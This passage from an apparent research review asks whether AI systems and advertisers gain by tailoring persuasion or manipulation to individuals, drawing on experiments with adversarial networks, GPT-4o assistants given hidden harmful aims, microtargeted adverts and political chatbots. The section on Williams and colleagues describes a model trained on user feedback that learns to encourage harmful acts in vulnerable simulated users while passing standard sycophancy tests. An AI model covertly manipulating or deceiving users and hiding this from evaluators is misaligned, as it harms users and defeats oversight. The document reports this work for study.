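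But a seller wouldn't have to rely on role-play. A model that gives the right number of African countries when it plays a particular person may still have learned that anchors influence people, and the seller could ask it which customers are most likely to be swayed by one. The failures of digital twins don't rule out that this would work. To test it, researchers would need reliable susceptibility scores to compare with the model's guesses, and the anchoring research suggests that such scores would be hard to get even from willing volunteers.

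## Have machines learned to exploit people's weaknesses in experiments?

Researchers have built several machines that changed volunteers' choices and beliefs without first measuring anyone's anchoring or loss aversion. But some of the most striking experiments can't show that targeting individuals helped, because they don't compare the machine with the best single approach used on everyone.

### An opponent trained on human choices

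In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first recorded how people played a simple game under ordinary conditions, and trained a neural network to predict a player's next choice from her earlier ones. They then trained a second program, the adversary, against this network, which stood in for a human player because training needed many thousands of games, far too many to play with real people. The adversary controlled part of the game, such as when rewards appeared, and earned points whenever the artificial player did what the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

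They used three games.

| Game | What the adversary controlled | What it knew about the player | Result with new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | Which choices would earn a reward | Her choices so far | 157 people chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance |
| Go/no-go | When the "don't press" signals appeared | Nothing | 139 people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the signals came at random |
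| Trust game | How much of an investment to pay back | Her investments so far | Against 209 people, it earned more than a partner that paid back random amounts |

In the first game, the adversary's goal was to make people prefer one of the two squares. It had to attach exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply reward the target square more often. It tended to put the target square's rewards where the player was about to find them and the other square's rewards where she was about to miss them. The target square therefore seemed more rewarding to her, although both squares had the same number of rewards.

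This works because people judge the squares by the rewards they find and can't see the rewards they miss. The adversary learned to exploit this from the choices of 484 people, none of whom were among the players it was later tested on. It also learned something specific to humans. Against a standard learning algorithm, it got the algorithm to choose the target only 55% of the time. An adversary trained on that algorithm got the artificial human player to choose the target only 58% of the time.

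The go/no-go result is the clearest case of a machine exploiting people without any information about them as individuals. Players had to press a key for a common signal and hold back for a rare one. The adversary had learned from 770 earlier players, who made more mistakes on the rare signal as the task went on, so it moved more of the rare signals towards the end. This produced about two extra errors in 350 trials. The adversary had no way to find out which players were prone to such errors. It might have done better with that information, because Hedge and colleagues found that students differed quite reliably in how often they wrongly pressed the key on a task of this type.

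The trust game ran for ten rounds. In each round, the player received 20 units of money and decided how much to invest with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. It usually began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and paid nothing in the last round. This also relies on a common pattern, since people generally invested more after a good repayment. (When the researchers rewarded the adversary for equal earnings instead of its own profit, the same method reduced the gap between the two sides.)

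### Watching a player and knowing a person

In both the squares game and the trust game, the adversary adapted to each player. For example, if a player tended to switch squares after a miss, the adversary could place a reward on the square the player had just left. Adapting in this way doesn't require people to have different weaknesses, even though it looks like personal targeting.

An adversary can benefit from watching someone's choices even if everyone would act the same way in that situation, just as a tennis player benefits from seeing her opponent run left before she hits the ball right. In a simulation, Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary on 1,000 artificial learners that all ran the same algorithm, with settings from an earlier study. The learners differed only in their past choices and luck, yet the adversary got them to choose the target 73% of the time.

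If the adversary did find real differences between human players, those differences only had to last a few minutes. Nobody tested whether what it had learned about the players still worked a month later.

The researchers also compared the adversary with chance. A more useful comparison would be with the best fixed schedule of rewards, worked out in advance and used for every player. If that schedule had led people to the target square 68% of the time, following each player's choices would have added only two percentage points, compared with 15 if the schedule had managed only 55%.

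### Assistants with a hidden aim

A conversation gives a machine more ways to influence someone than a game with two squares. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people imagined either buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with an upsetting situation, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options before and after talking to an assistant for at least ten turns.

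All the assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One tried to help. Another had secret instructions to steer people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases after talking to either manipulative assistant, compared with 13% for the helpful one. For purchases, the figure was about 60% for the manipulative assistants and either 28% or 36% for the helpful one, as the paper's abstract and results section give different numbers.

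These effects are large, but the choices were imaginary, and people may change their minds more quickly when no money is at stake. The list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched, so the hidden aim alone was enough to change their choices. Most people also described the manipulative assistants as helpful.

But the experiment can't show whether the assistants gained anything by fitting their approach to the person. All three, including the helpful one, received the user's scores on a short personality test, so the 29-point gap between the manipulative and helpful assistants in the emotional scenarios combines the effect of a harmful aim with any benefit from using the scores to pursue it. The gain from targeting would be zero if a manipulative assistant without the scores also reached 42%, but 12 points if it reached only 30%.

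The assistant with the list did vary its tactics. For instance, it created a sense of urgency more often when people were shopping and relied more on pleasant feelings when they were upset. But it was adapting to the topic, and may have treated anyone with the same problem the same way. People were also easier to steer in the shopping scenarios than in the emotional ones, so it makes sense to test each setting separately, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) proposes.

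Sabour and colleagues also looked for characteristics that made people easier to steer. People with lower self-esteem made more harmful choices when shopping. In the emotional scenarios, people who cared more about returning favours and following social norms made better choices. The other links they describe, such as those with unemployment and trust in AI, were not statistically significant, and none of the characteristics they highlight mattered in both settings. Because they used several questionnaires, one or two of these links could be flukes. This evidence gives a seller little reason to expect customers with low self-esteem to be easier to manipulate about anything except shopping.

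### Manipulation with and without a profile

A more recent experiment has the groups needed to measure a targeting gain. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics like investing, loneliness and online privacy. Some assistants had a harmful hidden aim, some had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user, and some had no hidden aim. Each kind had a personalised version, which received a profile of the user's background, personality, values and goals, and a generic version, which didn't. Before and after the conversation, people rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100.

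When the assistant had a harmful aim, the odds that someone's belief moved in the harmful direction were about twice as high. This figure combines the personalised and generic versions. Shen and colleagues were mainly interested in whether a model can predict changes in belief, so their main results don't include how much further the personalised assistants moved people than the generic ones, though the experiment's design could reveal this.

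Profiles did little to improve predictions of how people's ratings would change. The researchers gave four language models the text of each conversation and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. If the changes follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.46 would correctly predict whether someone's change was above or below the median about 65% of the time. When the models also received the person's profile, the correlation changed by less than 0.01 for three of them and rose from 0.38 to 0.42 for the fourth.

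This doesn't prove that profiles are useless to a manipulator. The models could read the whole conversation, including the person's replies, whereas a manipulator has to choose its approach before it sees them. With the personalised assistants, the conversation probably also contained some of the profile information. The correlations may also overstate how well the models predicted, because someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can hardly move up, so a model could predict part of the change from the first rating alone. Still, demographic facts and personality scores should have helped more than this if they were a good guide to who could be swayed.

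Another experiment from 2026 used the same kind of agent for everyone. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim. Some of them saw on-screen warnings about the agent's tactics and possible motives during the conversation, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the agent's aim than those of people who weren't warned. Because the experiment tested a defence, it can't show what a profile would have added to the agent's influence, but it suggests that people can resist a good deal of manipulation without warnings tailored to their own weaknesses.

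Sabour et al. and Shen et al. mostly tested GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Newer models may be better at manipulating people in general, better at using what they know about one person, or both. If a future experiment finds a larger effect, researchers won't be able to tell which ability has improved unless some participants talk to an equally capable manipulator that has no profile of them.

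### A model that learned whom to mislead

In one experiment, a model clearly learned to treat vulnerable users differently, but the users were simulated. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist, and users told it about something harmful they wanted to do. Some users were "gameable", meaning they would reward the model for encouraging them, while the others preferred sound advice.

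Each user came with background information, which included hints that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and to behave well with nearly everyone else. It learned to single them out because doing so earned more approval, without being told to look for vulnerable people. The result held even when the background information did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

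Within the simulation, a model earned the most reward by distinguishing between two groups of users. Encouraging everyone would have displeased 98% of users, and giving everyone sound advice would have missed extra approval from the other 2%. As with the customers who distrusted the "was" price, targeting works here because the same treatment has opposite effects on different people.

How well this would work on real people depends on how clearly they reveal what they are like. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 20 are gameable, and it recognises both types correctly 90% of the time. It would encourage 18 of the gameable users, but also 98 people who would dislike the encouragement. If losing one user's approval matters as much as winning another's, the chatbot has to be right more than 98% of the time for targeting to win more approval than it loses. A chatbot that acted only in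 the most obvious cases could succeed with lower overall accuracy, but it would miss some of the people it could exploit.

This was easier with simulated users than it would be with real ones, because the researchers created the two types and gave them different backgrounds. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce targeted manipulation if a minority of users are vulnerable and the model can tell who they are. It doesn't measure how many such people there are, or whether they stay vulnerable from one month to the next. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real users, but argue that the danger is worth taking seriously if even a small share of people would give this sort of feedback.

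Their results also show why this behaviour could be hard to notice. On standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as it had before training. A test that measures average behaviour will usually miss a model that misbehaves with one user in 50.

### Persuasion profiles

The most relevant evidence that real people respond differently to the same tactic, and do so persistently, is more than a decade old. Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion*, showed 179 students a series of science fiction novels, each with a reason for its selection. Some reasons appealed to popularity ("Over a million copies sold!"), some to authority and some to scarcity, while others were neutral. Every student rated books with each kind of reason, so the researchers could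 compare a student's response to an appeal with their response to a neutral reason. Calo's proposed test of anchoring works the same way.

On average, the appeals made students like the books more, but for many students the estimated effect of a particular appeal was negative. A seller therefore has good reason to choose a different appeal for each customer. A second study spread the test over three sessions about a week apart and found only slightly less variation, so passing moods can't explain most of the variation.

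In the first study, each student saw a given kind of appeal on only two books, so a student who happened to dislike those two would look as if the appeal had put her off. These differences also may not be biases, since a reader who prefers books that experts recommend may be using good evidence.

Personality questionnaires explained only a small part of the differences, much as profiles barely improved predictions in the experiment by Shen and colleagues. A seller would do better to learn how a customer responds by trying different appeals on her. The resulting record is called a persuasion profile. *Personalizing persuasive technologies*, by Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues, describes how to build one from behaviour or from a questionnaire about which kinds of persuasion a person tends to go along with.

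*Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012) tested the idea for six months on 1,129 users of a commercial fitness service. Users wore an activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. If a user hadn't done this for several days, the service emailed a reminder that used one of six kinds of appeal. The system then recorded whether the user uploaded data and used the result to choose that person's next reminder.

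To predict how well an appeal will work on one user, a system like this can combine her own record with everyone else's:

predicted success = (k + M × μ) ÷ (n + M)

Here n is the number of times she has received the appeal, k is the number of times it worked, and μ is its success rate among all users. M sets how much weight the system gives to other users. Suppose that an appeal to authority works 70% of the time in general but has worked on this user only three times out of ten. If M is 10, the prediction for her is (3 + 7) ÷ 20, or 50%. After only two reminders, both failures, it would still be (0 + 7) ÷ 12, or 58%. The hierarchical models described earlier pull estimates towards the average in the same way. The system also keeps trying appeals whose success rate is still uncertain, so that an unlucky start doesn't rule one out for good.

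A fitness service collects that evidence slowly. To try each of six appeals ten times on one person, it would have to send 60 reminders, and it only sends reminders to people who have stopped uploading.

Kaptein and van Halteren report that the reminders were more effective when the system adapted them to users' responses. The system measured real behaviour over months and didn't rely on any theory about a user's biases, so this is closer to what a firm would do than most experiments are. But a system like this learns both which appeals work best across all users and which users are exceptions. Only the second is a gain from targeting. The first tends to come sooner because every user's response helps to improve the estimate of μ in the formula.

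The same distinction matters for a trial in which 73 people received text messages for two weeks to help them snack less. *Adaptive persuasive systems*, which reports the trial, found that messages matched to people's scores on a persuasion questionnaire reduced snacking more than random or deliberately mismatched messages did. This is encouraging for personalisation, but the trial did not compare the matched messages with the best generic message.

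An invented example shows how much that could matter. Suppose everyone eats three fewer snacks a week after hearing what other people do, two fewer after hearing from an expert, and one fewer after hearing that an offer is about to end. If the questionnaire correctly picks the first kind of message for each person, the matched group will eat three fewer snacks, the random group two fewer on average, and a group that gets the worst match one fewer. The matched group would do much better than the others even though everyone in the trial responded to the messages in the same way, and sending all 73 people the message about what others do would have worked just as well.

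## How much does matching a written message to its reader add?

Like the snacking trial, many experiments on personalised advertising don't compare matched messages with the best generic one. The same sales figures can make matching look very valuable or almost worthless, depending on the comparison.

Suppose the coat shop makes two adverts, one showing the coat at a crowded party and the other on a quiet walk. It tries each advert on 1,000 outgoing customers and 1,000 reserved ones, and counts the sales.

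| Advert | Sales to 1,000 outgoing customers | Sales to 1,000 reserved customers |
|---|---|---|
| Party | 26 | 10 |
| Quiet walk | 24 | 30 |

The shop sells 56 coats if it shows each group the advert that suits it, 34 if it gets both groups wrong, and about 45 if it picks adverts at random. If it shows everyone the quiet walk, the best generic advert, it sells 54. Matching therefore sells 65% more coats than mismatching, 24% more than choosing at random, and 4% more than the best generic advert. Only the last comparison measures the gain from targeting, which is two coats.

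Comparing matched messages with mismatched ones can still show whether the fit between message and reader matters at all. If tailored messages work equally well on readers they weren't tailored to, their success must come from something else, such as better writing.

### Facebook adverts for introverts and extraverts

The best-known field experiments predate modern chatbots. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) reported three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people on Facebook and related services in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. The researchers had a database that linked millions of users' Facebook Likes to their scores on a personality questionnaire. Liking "Stargate", for example, was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion. Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by Likes,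 but not by personality.

In the first campaign, a British beauty retailer showed women adverts designed for either introverts or extraverts. Women who saw an advert that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw the other kind. The table shows purchases per million women reached, calculated from the published figures.

| Advert | Introverted audience | Extraverted audience |
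|---|---|---|
| Designed for introverts | 159 | 114 |
| Designed for extraverts | 81 | 144 |

With equal numbers of introverts and extraverts, matching would produce about 151 purchases per million women, compared with 98 for mismatching. The 54% advantage is therefore 53 extra purchases per million. But the retailer could also have shown everyone the advert for introverts, which would have produced about 136. Compared with that, matching adds 15 purchases per million, or 11%, and reduces the advertising cost of each sale from about £8.90 to £8.10.

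Even this gain is uncertain. It comes entirely from the extraverted women, who made 117 purchases after seeing the advert for extraverts and 90 after seeing the one for introverts. A difference of that size would occur by chance about one time in ten.

The second campaign promoted a crossword app to people who were high or low in openness, the personality trait of preferring novelty to convention. In the low-openness audience, 96 of every 10,000 people installed the app after seeing the matching advert, compared with 41 after seeing the other one. In the high-openness audience, the matching advert did slightly worse, with 48 installations per 10,000 compared with 54. The company would have done at least as well by showing everybody the advert for people low in openness, so there was no gain from targeting.

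In the third campaign, the researchers rewrote a game company's standard advert to suit an audience they had identified as introverted. Installations rose from 32 to 37 per 10,000 people. This comparison was with a generic message, but nobody had shown that the company's standard advert was the best one available. The researchers did report further evidence that the new advert's general appeal couldn't explain the whole improvement.

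Matz and colleagues considered their estimates conservative because they judged each person's personality from a single Like, and a fuller profile would probably have sorted people more accurately. But they chose Likes that indicated the extremes of each trait, and most people are nearer the middle, where the choice of advert probably matters less.

### Did Facebook show the adverts to similar people?

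Eckles, Gordon and Johnson raised the more basic objection that Facebook's advertising system had not assigned people to the adverts at random. An advertiser chooses an audience, but the platform selects who within it sees each advert, favouring people predicted to respond. If Facebook showed the extravert advert to keen buyers of make-up and the introvert advert to women who were just browsing, the extravert advert would sell more regardless of its message.

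Matz and colleagues replied that this process was very unlikely to explain their results. The first campaign gives them some support, because each advert did better with the audience it was written to match. For delivery alone to cause that, the system would have had to find better customers for the matching advert in both audiences. The results also held when the researchers controlled for age, but Facebook has much more information about its users than their age.

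Other details suggest that the objection is serious. In the crossword campaign, the matching advert reached 18,210 people in the low-openness audience, while the other reached 8,926, so Facebook's system may have been treating the two adverts differently. In the beauty campaign, people clicked on matching and mismatched adverts at the same rate, and the difference appeared only in purchases. The matching adverts may have attracted women who were more interested in buying, or Facebook may have sent those adverts to better customers from the start.

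Later work on advertising tests gives more reason for caution. Braun and Schwartz (2021), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, showed that platforms deliver different adverts to different mixes of users, even during a test meant to compare them. They say this can change the apparent size of an advert's advantage and even make the worse advert look better.

Another group of critics, Sharp and colleagues, argued that the 2017 findings counted against psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues disagreed in *Reply to Sharp et al* and described the effects as robust. The experiments make it plausible that some people respond better to adverts that suit their personality, but they are weak evidence that a retailer would earn much by knowing who those people are.

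### Learning which advert works on whom

An advertiser can try several messages on many people and see who responds to which, rather than guess what an introvert would like. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, used this method for adverts about American policy issues. They first tested the adverts in surveys, then used machine learning to predict which advert would be most persuasive for people with particular characteristics. In further survey experiments, they compared this targeting with showing everyone the advert that had tested best overall and with picking an advert at random.

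This method compares targeted and generic messages more fairly. The targeted group gets messages that have worked on similar people, and the generic message is one that did better than the others in a test. The researchers ran the experiments in surveys, so they could also assign people at random instead of letting an advertising platform decide who saw which message.

Behl and Zarbock (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Targeted Political Messaging*, estimated that when all the adverts were about the same policy, those targeted using only people's party affiliation moved opinion 70% more than generic ones. If a generic advert moved opinion by 3 points, for example, a targeted one would move it by about 5.

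But most of this advantage came from one of the two policies in the main experiment. It was even smaller in a second experiment, in which the researchers used people's characteristics to choose which policy to message them about. Political campaigns do this less often, because they usually want to change opinions on a particular issue.

Adding more traits brought no further benefit. MIT Sloan gives the example of combining ideology, age and moral values. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works." He was talking about targeting on many traits at once, so his comment doesn't contradict the 70% figure. Sending Democrats and Republicans different adverts needs very little personal data.

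One likely reason is that the traits overlap. A campaign that knows someone's party can already guess a good deal about their ideology and moral values. Another is that each extra trait divides the test data into smaller groups. Suppose a campaign tries ten adverts on 5,000 people, so that each advert gets 500 viewers, or 250 from each party. If the campaign also divides people by three age groups and three levels of religious belief, there are 18 groups, and each advert has only about 28 viewers in each.

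If people's opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the typical error in an advert's average score is about 1.6 points with 250 viewers and 4.7 points with 28. When the adverts really differ by only two or three points, the one that scores highest in a small group will often do so by chance. Machine learning can reduce this problem by combining information from similar groups, but that also makes the groups' predicted favourites more alike.

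### Messages written by GPT-4

A campaign can use a language model to write a new message for each reader instead of choosing from ten finished adverts. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested whether this helps. They recruited 8,587 Americans and recorded ten demographic and political characteristics of each, including age, occupation, religion and party.

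Some participants read a 200-word argument that GPT-4 had written for someone with their characteristics. Others read an argument written for someone with different characteristics, or a generic argument written without personal information. A control group read nothing. All participants then reported how much they supported the position. The table shows how many percentage points higher support was in each group than in the control group.

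| Issue | Generic message | Matched message | Mismatched message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

The matched messages were persuasive, but on average they did slightly worse than the generic ones. That gap could be due to chance, since a rough margin of error calculated from the published results runs from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of just under one point. A small gain from targeting is therefore still possible, but a large one is very unlikely for GPT-4 used in this way.

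Matched messages scored higher than generic ones only on digital privacy, and the difference was small enough to be luck. Mismatched messages did equally well on that issue, so the higher score can't have come from fitting the message to the reader. Giving GPT-4 an extra characteristic of the reader added only about 0.13 points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

Hackenburg and Margetts's "best message" was a generic text that GPT-4 wrote to be persuasive, without testing it against other versions. A campaign that tested 50 versions and used the winner would probably have a more persuasive generic message, which would be harder for matched messages to beat.

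The researchers suggest that the weakness may have arisen because GPT-4 misunderstood what particular groups believe, or reduced each group to its most common view. A message for an older religious Republican might then repeat clichés that annoy many people in that group. GPT-4 wrote the messages in July 2023. Newer models may avoid such mistakes, but they may also write better generic messages.

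A smaller German experiment had a similar result with a somewhat newer model, GPT-4o. Behl and Zarbock asked 271 people to choose between political values, such as lower taxes and a stronger safety net, and used the answers to write a profile of each person. Every message argued against the reader's existing view. On a scale from 1 to 9, readers' average agreement was 3.22 after generic messages, 3.05 after messages matched to their profiles and 2.95 after messages matched to the reverse of their profiles. The difference between generic and matched messages was not statistically significant.

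*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports the same pattern in two further experiments. Messages from an AI moved people's attitudes about 2.5 to 4 percentage points away from their original position, but messages customised for the reader were not demonstrably more persuasive than a single generic one.

### Small effects on many people

Some researchers give small effects more weight because a campaign can send messages to millions of people. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* covers four studies in which political adverts matched people's personalities to different degrees. To show what the results could mean in practice, the researchers simulated the responses of 100,000 people. Going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match persuaded 2,490 more of them, and going from the worst match to the best persuaded 11,405 more.

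The second number is more than four times the first because it uses a different comparison, as with the coat adverts. Neither measures how much a campaign would gain over its best generic advert. The simulation counted people as persuaded if they rated an advert above the middle of a five-point scale of persuasiveness, which they could do without changing their vote.

The researchers are right that a few thousand votes can decide an election, but matching adds only the votes a campaign wouldn't have won by sending its best generic message to millions of people. If that message persuades 5,000 people in every 100,000 and matched messages persuade 5,200, matching gains the campaign 200 votes per 100,000 people.

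### When personalised text beats generic text

A few experiments have found that matched messages have an advantage over generic text. In one, researchers invited back 297 people whose personality they had measured six to nine months earlier. They picked each person's most unusual trait and asked ChatGPT for adverts to suit it. For example, they asked it to advertise a weekend in Rome to someone low in conscientiousness. For comparison, they asked ChatGPT only for a short advert for the same product.

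People who first saw the personalised advert for Rome said they would spend $117 more on the trip than people who first saw a generic one. The difference was $58 when each person's answers to both adverts were compared. For a pair of trainers, the same two comparisons showed increases of $5 and $2 respectively, neither of them statistically significant. All four figures are based on what people said they would spend, not on purchases.

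The Rome result shows an advantage over a generic advert, but that advantage may not come from matching the advert to the reader. Asking ChatGPT to write for a careless or adventurous person gives it something specific to write about, which may make the advert livelier for everyone. To check this, the researchers would have needed to show some people an advert written for somebody else. They had compared differently tailored adverts in earlier experiments. In one, 320 people each saw a single version of an iPhone advert, and matching improved their ratings of the advert but did not reliably increase what they said they would pay.

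*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested all three kinds of message with real money. Participants received a ten-cent bonus to keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each charity had a short social media post, written by either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Two posts were matched to the participant's age, sex, politics and religiosity, two were generic, and two were written for someone with the opposite characteristics.

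In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalised posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, each personalised post received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a falsely personalised one. Since the falsely personalised posts did no better than the generic ones, the advantage seems to have come from matching the post to the reader. Personalised posts received 23% more than generic ones, a difference of about a quarter of a cent per post.

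The second experiment also doesn't show that personalisation would make people more generous overall. Participants saw all six posts on one page and divided a fixed sum between them, so a personalised post could have gained money that would otherwise have gone to another charity. That would still matter to a charity competing for donors.

Personalising an AI-written post to the wrong characteristics seems to make it less persuasive than a generic one. In the second experiment, participants rated GPT-4.5's generic posts at 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its correctly personalised posts at 4.93 and its falsely personalised posts at 4.55. Because correct personalisation brought no gain on those ratings, a charity that guessed some donors' characteristics wrongly would have done better to send everyone the generic post. Real mistakes would usually be milder, though, because a charity that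 is wrong about a donor's religion may still be right about her age.

The advantage of personalised text may also disappear outside surveys. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026), three language models wrote adverts for four demographic groups, and the researchers ran them as live campaigns on Meta's platforms. The models personalised the adverts by changing the tone, adding themes that might interest the group, or emphasising different parts of the source material. None of these approaches significantly increased engagement over adverts that weren't personalised, and some reduced it for some groups.

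El Fraihi and colleagues also surveyed people about the adverts and found that their ratings could differ from how users behaved, which is a reason to be cautious about the many experiments that rely only on people's ratings of how persuasive a message is. Their campaigns had the same problem as the 2017 experiments, because Meta's system chose who saw each advert. They found that personalised wording alone could shift delivery towards the intended group by up to 8%. Personalised text might therefore benefit an advertiser by helping the platform reach the right people, even if it is no more persuasive once they see it.

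### Personality, politics and biases

None of these experiments matched a message to a measured cognitive bias. Matz and colleagues matched messages to personality, as did the experiment with advertisements for Rome. Behl and Zarbock matched them to political values, and El Fraihi and colleagues to demographic groups. The two largest tests comparing matched AI-written messages with generic and mismatched ones used demographics together with politics or religion.

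Writers often describe such targeting as if it exploited weaknesses. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) defines microtargeting as fitting messages to "personal vulnerabilities". In its three studies, matched adverts kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. But these adverts, like Cambridge Analytica's profiles, were based on people's personalities rather than their biases.

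Personality is also much easier to measure than most biases. When the people in the Rome experiment retook the personality questionnaire after six to nine months, the average correlation with their earlier scores was 0.88. The average for the biases that Stango and Zinman measured was 0.33, though over three years. If advertisers gain little from such an accurate profile, a noisier profile of biases would have to identify much larger differences in how people respond to be more useful.

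To find out whether such differences exist, researchers could measure people's loss aversion several times, then test two home insurance adverts on them. One advert would describe what a burglary could cost, and the other would describe the peace of mind of being insured. If the burglary advert worked better on everyone, including the least loss-averse, the insurer would have no use for the loss-aversion scores.

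## How much does personalisation add in conversation with a chatbot?

Unlike an advert, a chatbot can ask people what they think and answer their objections. Researchers often report only the persuasive effect of the whole conversation, compared with having no persuasive conversation. Only the part of that effect that depends on personal data counts as a gain from targeting.

Suppose that out of every 100 visitors to the coat shop's website, 10 buy a coat without any help, 18 buy one after talking to a chatbot, and 19 buy one after talking to a chatbot that uses their profile. Eight of the nine extra coats then come from the conversation and only one from the profile, although the shop could truthfully say that its personalised chatbot nearly doubles sales.

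### The largest experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured both quantities with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then again at the end of the experiment. In between, most of them talked for an average of nine minutes to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one of 707 political positions. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

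The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversations:

- They gave the model the person's first rating and a written explanation of it.
- They trained models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the same information and nine further facts about the person, such as age, party, trust in AI and how much the issue mattered to them.
- They used a reward model, a second model that predicts how far each possible reply will move someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. In a random half of the conversations, the reward model could also see the personal data.

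Hackenburg and colleagues report in the journal version that conversations without personal data moved people's opinions by 8.5 points on average. Personal data added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). This gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it made up only about 5% of the total effect. It was similar for all three personalisation methods and never exceeded one point.

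The table compares this gain with the effects of other changes. The last row is a prediction from the trend across models of different sizes.

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open-weight models) | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
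| Choosing replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |

Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%. For example, using a reward model raised the effect of a small Llama model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But for commercial models, the reward model helped hardly more than personal data did. Companies' own training seems to matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

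### Facts or psychology?

Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim in a conversation. If the claims caused the difference, using personal data added as much persuasion as one or two extra claims. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, one of the senior researchers, said that chatbots change attitudes "by providing many factual claims that support their side".

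The researchers also told some models to use strategies from the psychology of persuasion. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. In moral reframing, the persuader ties the argument to the other person's values. Both strategies require learning something about the person, and both worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

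But a chatbot can take advantage of a bias by giving information. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This could mislead people who take a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case and don't check them. If so, the chatbot would be exploiting a bias that most people probably share, and it wouldn't need to know who was most prone to it.

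### GPT-4 in a debate

The result most often cited in favour of personalisation comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In their study, 900 people took part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent also received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. People rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

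The table shows how much each kind of opponent changed the odds that a person would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data about that person.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

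Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose we compare someone who debated GPT-4 with someone who debated a human, and one of them ends up agreeing more with their opponent. If GPT-4 and the human were equally persuasive, the odds that the one who agreed more had debated GPT-4 would be 1, or a 50% chance. Raising these odds by 81.2% makes them 1.812, or a 64.4% chance (1.812 ÷ 2.812). So GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive in 64.4% of such comparisons, leaving out ties. This doesn't mean that it changed 64.4% of people's minds or persuaded 81.2% more people.

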